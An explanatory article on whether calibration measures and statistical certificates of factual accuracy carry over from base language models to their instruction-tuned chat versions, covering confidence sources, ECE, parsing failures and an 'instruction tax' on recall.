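# Do calibration and certification of factual knowledge carry over from base to instruction-tuned language models?

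## What are base and chat models, and what does it mean to calibrate or certify their factual knowledge?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text to put high probability on the token that actually follows. The result is a base model. Most people never use a base model, because ChatGPT and similar products run on chat models (also called instruction-tuned models), which developers make by training a base model further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant.

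Base and chat models both get many facts right and many wrong, often in the same fluent tone. Calibration tries to give each answer a confidence level that matches how often such answers are right. Certification uses test data and stated assumptions to derive an upper limit on how often the model errs.

Much of the early evidence concerns base models. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an influential study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) worked almost entirely with base models and tested a chat-style model only in a brief side experiment. Developers publish little about the calibration of their own models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration figures. It therefore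 matters whether results from base models carry over to the models people use.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Suppose someone wants to know the area of Vygozero, a lake in north-western Russia. The network contains no table in which to look this up. The program running it picks a next token according to the network's probabilities, adds that token to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the steps:

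$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 therefore has probability 0.4.

How the program picks each token depends on a setting called the sampling temperature, $T$. The network gives every token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ the program samples from the probabilities that the network learned. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and higher ones flatten the distribution. For example, three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T=1$ have probabilities of roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T=0.5$, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T=2$. Temperature therefore changes how often the same network gives a particular answer, so any claim about a model's success rate needs to state the temperature.

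A base model needs a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked for the area of Vygozero with a completion prompt. It gives the areas of other lakes in full sentences (68,800 square kilometres for Lake Victoria, 536 for the Bodensee) and then breaks off after "The total area of Vygozero is". The prompt contains no question or instruction. The most likely continuation is a number, and the program cuts the output at the first line break.

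Turning a base model into a chat model usually takes several rounds of training. The first is supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this as training on pairs of prompts and good responses with the same next-token loss as before, so only the text changes. The next stage, preference or reward training, changes the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers without a reward model, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. For tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, a simple program can assign the reward based on whether the answer is correct.

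Pretraining uses far more data than the later stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the main pretraining run for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model family, covered 6 trillion tokens. For the reasoning version, the developers then used about 2.3 million worked examples for supervised fine-tuning, about 200,000 preference pairs, and about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. They also released a checkpoint after each stage, which lets researchers find out which stage causes a given change instead of comparing only the first and last models. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) made this kind of stage-by-stage comparison for a different kind of judgment, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. In the two model families with checkpoints for each stage, the change in the answers arose during supervised fine-tuning.

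A chat model normally receives its input inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers around each turn of the conversation. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes the template for Gemma, the model family that Khalil and Mourad used for the lakes. When a user types "What is the area of Vygozero?", the software puts an opening marker and the word "user" before the question and a closing marker after it. It then adds another opening marker and the word "model", and the network continues the text from there.

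Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses that chat models still just continue a sequence of tokens. If the software leaves out the marker for the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The guide also shows two chat models built on the same base model that use different markers, and Google changed its own markers with Gemma 4, as its *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* documents.

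A base model with a completion prompt and a chat model with its template differ in both their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the text they receive. If the chat model gives worse confidence values, either difference could be responsible. Researchers can separate the two by adding a third condition, in which the chat model gets the plain prompt without a template. Khalil and Mourad included this condition, as did Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

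### Where a confidence number comes from

Confidence here means a number between 0 and 1 taken as the model's probability that an answer is correct. Researchers usually get it from four sources.

The most direct method is to compute the probability of the answer tokens with the product formula above. It works best when the prompt lists lettered options, because each answer is then a single letter. In free text, different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them. For a question about the first president, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the longer wording gets a lower probability simply because its product has more factors. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes the common fix for length, which is to take the $n$-th root of the product, but this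 doesn't fix the split between wordings.

Measuring agreement among samples avoids the wording problem. The researcher asks the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the share in the largest group as the semantic confidence. For lake areas, Khalil and Mourad drew 64 samples and grouped numbers within 5% of each other, so if 48 samples fell into one group, the semantic confidence would be 0.75. The method doesn't need token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) used ten samples per question for this reason. The weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured the correlation between agreement and correctness in twelve settings and found it was always positive but never above 0.6. Accepting every answer with high agreement would still include many wrong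 ones.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a third method, P(True). The researcher samples an answer from the model, then shows it the question, that answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability the model assigns to (A) is its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were mostly near 50% and poorly calibrated; adding examples made them much better calibrated. The usefulness of this kind of self-check depends on the questions. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the 80% of questions on which its confidence was highest. On the ARC-Challenge benchmark, its error rate was 36.9% when confidence was measured by averaging token log-probabilities and 27.1% with self-checking. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, self-checking lowered the error rate only from 44.4%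 to 39.5%, and summing the token log-probabilities did better, at 37.5%.

Finally, you can ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered seven expressions, starting from "very low" and ending at "very high", and mapped them to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. Stated confidence is the form of confidence that ordinary users see. It tends to be high. Shorinwa and colleagues report that the percentages fall mostly between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five.

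### Calibration, and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so it doesn't identify which individual answers are wrong. A model that is mostly wrong can still be perfectly calibrated if its confidence is suitably low.

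The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Ten invented answers, sorted into bins of width 0.2, show the calculation (the empty bins drop out):

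| Bin | Confidence and result of each answer | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.95 right, 0.90 right, 0.90 wrong, 0.85 right | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.75 right, 0.70 wrong, 0.70 right, 0.65 wrong | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.35 wrong, 0.25 right | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.18$$

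The confidence is off by 18 percentage points on average. This average does not show that confidence is too high in the upper two bins and too low in the bottom one.

ECE also depends on the bins. Sorting the same ten answers into two bins of five, the most confident and the least confident, lowers the result to 0.10 without any change to the model. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and counted only the model's top choice on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and counted the confidence in all four options. An ECE of 0.05 in one study and 0.10 in the other therefore wouldn't show that either model is better calibrated.

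The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - o_i)^2$$

The Brier score for the ten answers is about 0.26, where lower is better. The wrong answer with confidence 0.90 adds the most, contributing 0.81 of the 2.595 total before dividing by ten.

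Ranking is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, and neither calibration nor ECE captures it. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5. The table has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 16 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 16/24, or 0.67.

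Calibration can change without a matching change in ranking. If we give all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, which is their overall accuracy, the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score improves slightly, to 0.24, but the AUROC drops to 0.5, so the confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad. If we instead halve every confidence in the table, the order stays the same, so the AUROC stays at 0.67, while the ECE rises to 0.25. A chat model could in principle lose its calibration and keep its ranking, which would be much easier to repair than losing its ranking and keeping its calibration.

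The choice of confidence source can matter as much as the choice of model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Its ECE was 0.057 with answer-token probabilities, 0.027 with P(True), 0.173 with stated percentages and 0.275 with the verbal scale. The claim that base models are well calibrated therefore holds here for the first two sources but is hard to defend for the verbal scale.

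### What a certificate covers

ECE measures calibration on one set of answers. A certificate is a statement about a model's answers that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. For example, we might certify with 95% confidence that a model answers a particular prompt correctly at least 70% of the time at temperature 1. Certificates for factual answers cover different quantities, which are often confused with one another.

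The narrowest measure of factual knowledge is the success rate on one prompt. For a fixed text, set of weights and temperature, the model has some probability of producing a correct answer. Kadavath and colleagues estimated it by drawing 30 samples per question and counting the correct ones. Since the samples are independent, a standard binomial bound turns the count into a certificate. But a high success rate doesn't always indicate knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 is right about 75% of the time if it picks integers at random.

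The sampled answers also have to be checked against the truth. *CITE* (2026) certifies which answer a model gives most often, which requires no answer key. This certifies agreement among the answers, so the certificate is equally valid when the most common answer is wrong.

People usually want to know whether a model gets a fact right however the question is worded, or how well it answers questions across a whole field. The relevant quantity is then the success rate over a distribution of prompts, which is the average chance of a correct answer when the prompt is drawn at random from a defined collection. This rate can differ greatly from the success rate on a single prompt. *PROOF* (2026) tested 18 open chat-model deployments on 18,486 multiple-choice questions in nine controlled formulations, and neutral rewording alone changed accuracy by as much as 26.5 percentage points. A certificate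 for one wording is therefore weak evidence about another. The relevance of a certificate over a distribution also depends on which prompts the distribution contains, because every model's accuracy in that benchmark varied by at least 19 points between subject areas.

A third quantity is the error rate of a rule for answering or abstaining. The rule is usually a threshold: answer if the confidence is at least $\tau$, otherwise decline. Its error rate counts only the questions that the system answers,

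$$R = \Pr(\text{answer wrong} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \tau)$$

and it always comes paired with the share of questions answered, since a system that declines nearly everything can have very few errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one way to certify such a rule. The researchers estimate the error rate at each possible threshold on labelled questions, compute an upper confidence bound for each, and choose the most permissive threshold whose bound stays under the target. Good ranking helps the system answer more questions for the same error rate, but it certifies nothing by itself.

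These bounds can look weak on small samples. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) froze its thresholds and then counted errors on separate data. For one rule on a small Gemma chat model, it found no errors of one type in 41 cases. It could certify only that the error rate was below 7%, because a true rate of 7% would still produce no errors in 41 cases about one time in twenty.

Split conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold for which answers to include in a set of candidates. It certifies how often that set contains the correct answer, a rate called coverage. As *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a guarantee about the set doesn't control the error rate among individually accepted answers. A set of five cities that includes the right one counts as a success, even if the user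 can't tell which one is right. Papers on abstention often use "coverage" differently, to mean the share of questions answered.

### What "transfer" could mean

Suppose a team has a base model that answers factual questions when its confidence is at least 0.8 and abstains otherwise. They have measured its calibration and found it good, and they have a certificate that at most 10% of the answers it gives are wrong. If they then replace it with its chat version, asking whether these results "transfer" could mean any of four things.

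Someone who asks whether calibration carries over might be asking whether the chat model is calibrated too. Only measurement can settle this, and the result may depend on the model family, the kind of question and the source of confidence.

They might want to keep a fitted number, in this case the threshold of 0.8 (or a temperature chosen to correct the base model's confidence). This can fail even if the chat model ranks its answers well. If tuning pushes nearly all confidence values above 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 filters out almost nothing. Khalil and Mourad's system names a person's city of death only if at least 40% of 128 samples agree on it. They refit thresholds like this one whenever they change the number of samples or of examples in the prompt, and switching from the base model's weights to the chat model's is a bigger change than either.

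Or the team could discard the old numbers and repeat the procedure on the chat model, collecting its answers to labelled questions, fitting a new threshold and computing a new bound. Whether this is valid depends on the method's assumptions, which are typically about the data. Conformal methods, for instance, assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration and test scores could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. This assumption doesn't require a base model, or even a well-calibrated one. A chat model with poor confidence values can therefore get a valid certificate, but it will abstain more often.

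The most ambitious goal is to carry over the guarantee itself, so that the base model's certificate implies something about the chat model with no new labels. This would require a separate limit on how much further training changed the answers, because the certificate covers only the base model's outputs and training can make those outputs more or less accurate. For example, if a base model answers a certain prompt correctly 90% of the time, its chat version might answer it correctly always or never, and the base model's certificate would be equally true in both cases.

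## Why do base models often fail to answer in the expected format?

A base model has learned to continue documents, and many kinds of document contain a bare question. "What is the area of Vygozero?" might come from a quiz, where the next line is probably another question, or from a forum post whose writer goes on to explain why they want to know. It might also open a page about the lake that gives the correct figure, followed by several paragraphs about fishing. All three continuations are reasonable predictions, but only the last contains an answer, and a scoring program may fail to extract it.

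Adding an instruction such as "Answer Yes or No" doesn't reliably help. A base model continues the instruction like any other text, and many documents containing that sentence are worksheets with blank spaces, so the model may produce a blank instead of an answer. Base models haven't had the supervised fine-tuning that makes a direct answer the likely continuation.

A model may therefore score low on a factual benchmark because it lacks the facts or because it produced nothing that the scoring program could recognise as an answer.

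### How much of the Pinocchio gap was format?

An older study shows how hard it is to separate the two. *Do Large Language Models Know About Facts?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Pinocchio, a benchmark of 20,713 factual questions to be answered Yes, No or Not Sure Enough. It reported that models without instruction tuning (OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA, each with about 7 billion parameters) scored 16 points lower on average than models with it.

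OPT failed most visibly. When the prompt held only an instruction and a question, it often repeated the question until it hit the length limit, or returned nothing at all. The published results leave its scores blank for both kinds of prompt without worked examples, but list an overall accuracy of 18.8%. That is about half of the 37.4% it averaged with worked examples, and roughly what you get if you count the blanks as zeros.

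BLOOM's results also look like a format problem. It scored 6.6% when given worked examples that reasoned step by step before answering. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so missing knowledge can't explain that score. Hu and colleagues read the untuned models' outputs and found that the reasoning prompts led to long stretches of related material in place of a verdict.

For a cleaner comparison we can look at LLaMA-7B next to Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, two models that other developers made by tuning LLaMA. Their accuracies on Pinocchio, in percent, were:

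| Model | Instruction only | Worked examples | Worked examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 31.8 | 36.8 | 35.3 |
| Alpaca-7B (tuned) | 40.2 | 37.9 | 39.4 |
| Vicuna-7B (tuned) | 33.2 | 35.5 | 48.5 |

With an instruction alone, Alpaca leads its base model by 8.4 points. With worked examples, the lead shrinks to 1.1 points, and Vicuna falls slightly behind LLaMA. We would expect this if the tuned models' advantage came mostly from giving the right kind of output. But in the last column, Vicuna gains 13 points from the reasoning examples while LLaMA gains nothing, so tuning seems to have also improved Vicuna's ability to reason its way to a label.

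Format probably explains a large part of the 16-point gap, but its exact share is unclear. The tuned group also includes OpenAI's commercial models of the time, which have no base version in the comparison, so some of the gap comes from comparing different model families.

### Making the answer the likely continuation

The most common remedy is the completion prompt. Khalil and Mourad's rule is "Never ask a question", and their completion system outperforms the chat version of the same model. The choice of examples in the prompt also matters. If every lake in the prompt were huge, the model would lean towards huge numbers, so they took one example from each fifth of the range of sizes in the training data. For questions that may have no answer, such as where a living person died, about a third of the examples end in "none" so that the model has a pattern to follow for an empty answer.

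Completion prompts create a new problem because a base model may well continue the pattern after it answers, giving the area of Vygozero and then the area of another lake. Cutting the output at the first line break fixes this for the lake prompt, where every example takes up exactly one line. The same cut would remove the answer from the output of a model that opens with a line of small talk and answers on the next line.

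Completion prompts matter beyond factual questions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compares how base and chat models sample from known distributions, a comparison that also requires one readable choice from every call.

### Scoring options instead of generating text

If a question has fixed options, researchers can also avoid the problem by computing the probability of each option as a continuation of the prompt and choosing the most probable one. The model generates no text, so it can't answer in the wrong format.

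Researchers can compare the probabilities of the possible answers in two ways, which can give very different scores. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, illustrates both with a school science question about what the Earth's core is mainly made of. In the letter format, the prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as A to D, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the four letters. In the text format (also called the cloze format), the prompt omits the options, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the four words after "Answer:".

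The text format is closer to what a base model learned to do, but raw probabilities favour some options for reasons unrelated to truth. Longer answers lose, and a common correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of characters. Rare wordings lose too. As Holtzman, West and colleagues pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* (2021), if only "PC" is on the list of options, the probability that went to "computer" is lost. Their correction divides by how likely the option is without the question. In the version that OLMES uses, the score of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is

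$$\text{score}(a) = \ln \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid \text{“Answer:”})}$$

Suppose the right answer is "whirlpool bath" and a wrong option is "puddle". After the question, the model gives them probabilities of 0.002 and 0.010 (the numbers here are invented), so "puddle" ranks higher. After "Answer:" alone, their probabilities are 0.00001 and 0.001. The question makes "whirlpool bath" 200 times more likely and "puddle" only 10 times more likely, so the right answer gets the higher corrected score.

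Holtzman and colleagues found consistent gains from their correction across the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. But competition between wordings cannot cause every mistake. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that it can matter only when the total probability of strings outside the list of options is at least as large as the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and all strings outside the list together have 0.1, then moving that 0.1 anywhere cannot change the winner.

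The letter format avoids both corrections, since every option is a single letter. But the model has to connect the letters to the options, and base models learn to do this late. Gu and colleagues evaluated 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in both formats. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored close to random guessing with letters but above it with answer texts. The strongest, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with texts. Gu and colleagues also tracked OLMo-7B-0424 through its training. Its letter scores on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens and then overtook its text scores.

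For this reason, OLMES scores each model in both formats and keeps the better result, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) did the same for its base models. Small models still need the text format. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) left letter-format MMLU out of its main results because every model with 1 billion parameters scored at chance, and it scored the answer texts instead.

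The format affects calibration as well as accuracy. A small base model that knows many of the answers but can't use letters might give each letter a probability of about 25%. It would be right about 25% of the time, so its expected calibration error would be close to zero. This result would be uninformative, because testing the same model in the text format would show differences between what it knows and what it doesn't. In the text format, however, a corrected score is no longer a probability. Rescaling the scores to add up to one creates a new confidence measure, and the calibration of the original probabilities doesn't transfer to it.

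Option scoring also tests an easier skill than answering, because the model only has to pick "iron" from a list of four rather than produce it. A certificate for option scoring is no evidence that the model would succeed as often when producing the answer itself.

### What to do with output that doesn't parse

When the model does generate text, a program (the parser) has to extract the answer, and sometimes it finds none. Suppose we draw 100 samples from a base model for one prompt. The parser finds an answer in 60 of them, and 45 of those answers are correct. The measured success rate is 45% if we count the 40 samples with no extracted answer as wrong, and 75% (45 out of 60) if we drop them.

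Whether unparsed samples are counted affects confidence in the same way. If the 45 correct samples all give the same answer, its semantic confidence is 0.45 when all samples count and 0.75 when only parsed ones do. A system that answers only above 0.5 would abstain in the first case and answer in the second. Khalil and Mourad compute agreement over parsed samples only. If only 40 of their 128 samples for a person's city of death parsed, and 20 of those named the same city, agreement would be 50%. That would pass their 40% threshold, although only 16% of all samples named that city.

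Certificates differ just as much. At 95% confidence, the standard binomial bound certifies a success rate of at least 36% from 45 correct answers in all 100 samples, and at least 64% from 45 correct answers in the 60 readable samples. Both bounds are valid. The first applies to the chance that a sample from this prompt is both readable and correct, which is the bound needed for a system that samples once and shows the user whatever comes out. The second applies to the chance that a readable sample is correct, which fits a system that keeps sampling until the parser accepts an answer.

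Tuning can move the two numbers in opposite directions. Here is the same base model next to an invented chat version that almost always gives a readable answer:

| | Parsed | Correct | Success over all 100 samples | Success over parsed samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 45 | 45% | 75% |
| Chat model | 98 | 60 | 60% | 61% |

One team could report that tuning raised the success rate by 15 points and another that tuning lowered it by 14, and both could have done the arithmetic correctly. Dropping questions with unreadable answers from a benchmark also changes which questions the certificate covers, because the remaining ones may be easier.

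The 40 unparsed samples could also contain correct answers that the parser missed, which would be a measurement error. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports a text-classification task, with five worked examples in the prompt, where the original parser failed on 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's outputs because the model put a colon and formatting characters before the label. Correcting the parser raised the F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, from 0.256 to 0.785.

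There is no agreed convention for scoring responses whose answers can't be parsed. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them. In a hand-checked sample of 500 responses, its parser failed on 1.3%, mostly because the model gave contradictory answers, buried the answer in thousands of tokens, or repeated a character endlessly. The paper justifies the exclusion on the grounds that these are genuine failures of the model. That seems backwards, because a response that fails through the model's own fault gives the user no usable answer and should count as wrong. The choice hardly matters at 1.3%, and it matters even less in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), which also excludes unparsed responses but extracted an answer from 99.9% of all responses.

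Parsing failures matter a great deal when they are frequent or unequal. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching parser failed on 97.6% of ARC-Challenge answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM and on 0.0% from the 9-billion version, so comparing the two models' scores would mostly measure how well the parser worked. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models behave when their inputs and outputs are compressed, counts unparsed answers as wrong, so an increase in parsed answers can look like a gain in accuracy. For one small Gemma model, the share of science answers that parsed rose by 38.7 points when the outputs became shorter. The study therefore reports accuracy gains from shorter outputs only where at least 95% of the longer outputs parsed, a requirement that 45 of its 80 combinations of model, dataset and setting failed to meet.

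Reporting the parse rate next to the success rate takes no extra work and resolves most of the ambiguity. A reader who knows that 60 of 100 samples parsed and 45 were right can calculate the success rate over all samples (45%) or over parsed samples (75%).

### The mirror problem in chat models

Tuning fixes most of these failures but introduces another. A chat model may begin its reply with "Sure" or "I believe the answer is". A person can still read the answer, but this breaks the letter format, which uses only the first token. The researcher can still pick the most probable letter from A to D, however small the probabilities, but it may not match the letter the model goes on to write.

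In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) told six chat models to reply with only a single letter. They then compared each model's most likely first letter with the answer in its written reply, which a trained classifier extracted. On MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B Chat, whose accuracy was 41.0% by written answers and 34.9% by first letters. For Mixtral 8x7B, the accuracies were almost identical, at 66.3% and 65.9%, but the answers still differed on 9.0% of questions. Similar accuracies can therefore hide disagreement on individual questions. This matters for calibration because, if the first letter is C and the written answer is A, the probability of C is not the model's confidence in the answer the user reads.

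Worked examples can make this worse. On opinion questions, Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B Chat a template that ended in "Answer: C". The first-letter method then gave C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the instruction only asked the model to start with a letter. OLMES uses examples with a balanced mix of correct letters to limit this kind of bias. A follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more stable than first-token choices when the researchers perturbed the questions. Stability was similar only for Mistral, where the two methods usually agreed.

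The mismatch persisted in newer models. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found that the most likely first token was an option letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The parsing problem has a large effect on measured accuracy here. Accuracy is 6.4% if answers without a letter count as wrong, but it would be 67% if those questions were dropped. Comparing only the probabilities of the four letters gives 63.1%.

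Their remedy is a completion prompt inside the chat template. The researcher writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "The correct option is:", and reads off the next token. This raised Llama's share of valid first tokens from 9.5% to 99.3%. The gain was smaller for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, whose share rose from 10.7% to 41.2%.

Calibration improved too, with no change to the weights. Llama's adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that fits its bins to the data, fell from 0.206 to 0.129 on MMLU. Some of the miscalibration found in chat models may therefore come from measuring confidence before the model starts to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues guard against this in their comparison of base and chat models by placing "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn. Calibration figures or certificates obtained this way describe a chat model when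 someone else starts its reply, which users of ordinary chat products don't normally do.

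## Does instruction tuning change what a model knows or only how it answers?

A chat model sometimes gives a readable but wrong answer where its base model gave the right one, so format failures don't explain every difference between the two. The extra training may have destroyed the information, or the weights may still hold it but the prompt no longer brings it out. A better prompt could recover the fact only in the second case.

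A fact is encoded if the model's weights hold it, recallable if some prompt gets the model to produce it, and given if the model produces it under the prompt in use. Leaving aside lucky guesses and answers the model works out from other facts, every given fact is recallable and every recallable fact is encoded, but the reverse doesn't hold. A certified success rate measures only what the model gives, because it counts answers to particular prompts.

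A model can stop giving a correct answer that it can still recall, without any change to its weights. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) picked questions that a chat model answered correctly in two wordings, then argued for a false answer over several turns until the model adopted it. They asked the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 the question again in 46 such conversations. It answered 16 correctly with the whole conversation in the prompt, and 42 when they replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral reply. The same comparison showed no statistically significant difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested.

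### Testing whether a fact is encoded

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines encoding by behaviour, because nobody can read a fact directly off the weights. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. To test whether a model encodes a fact, the researchers show the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. In one version the model continues the sentence, and in the other a direct question replaces the last sentence. The passage resembles the text in which the fact probably appeared during pretraining, so it gives the model the best chance of producing the answer.

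They draw eight answers to each question $q$ and compute the share that is correct, $g(q)$. The two definitions are then

$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one encoding task}$$

$$\text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all four knowledge questions}$$

The model answers the knowledge questions without seeing the passage. Two are direct, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two are reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. "Known" is therefore a stricter condition than "recallable", which requires only one successful prompt.

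Calderon and colleagues test knowledge with and without "thinking", meaning that the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. This gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
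| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that models trained to reason had missed, but at most 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding tests. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded.

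Rare facts are harder to recall than popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared how well Gemini 3 Pro encoded and recalled facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. The model encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

The study doesn't compare any of the 13 models with its base version, so these results don't measure the effect of tuning. They do show that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a fact is missing from the model, especially if the fact is obscure.

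### The instruction tax

Khalil and Mourad compared base and tuned versions and call the loss they found the "instruction tax". They used a competition in which models fill gaps in a knowledge base without looking anything up. It covers six relations: a place's area, a venue's seating capacity, an award's winners, the exchanges where a company's shares trade, a country's neighbours, and the city where a person died.

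The first test was a quick probe of 100 questions about areas. It used several wordings for each model, drew 8 to 12 samples, and counted any number within 5% of the truth as correct. Voted accuracy is the share of questions for which the most frequent answer is correct. The sampling ceiling is the share for which the correct answer appears at least once, so no method of choosing among the samples can score higher.

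| Model family | Base, completion prompt | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion prompt | Sampling ceiling, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 to 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 to 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 to 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 to 0.87 |

The third column of scores separates the effect of the weights from that of the prompt. Giving the tuned Gemma 3 27B the base model's type of prompt changed its accuracy by only 0.01, while swapping the weights under that type of prompt changed it by 0.30. The chat template therefore can't be the main cause of the gap between the base and tuned models. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 0.06 if we treat them as independent. A gap of 0.29 is far too large to be due to chance, but the gaps of 0.08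 for Gemma 2 and Mistral Nemo could be.

The full system was then scored on 475 test questions. The base Gemma 3 27B reached 0.684 with completion prompts, and the tuned version reached 0.568 through chat. The gap varied a great deal between relations:

| Relation | Tuned, chat | Base, completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.617 | 0.820 | 0.203 |
| Seating capacity | 0.160 | 0.316 | 0.156 |
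| City of death | 0.480 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
| Stock exchange | 0.784 | 0.872 | 0.088 |
| Award winners | 0.271 | 0.338 | 0.067 |
| Neighbouring countries | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.012 |

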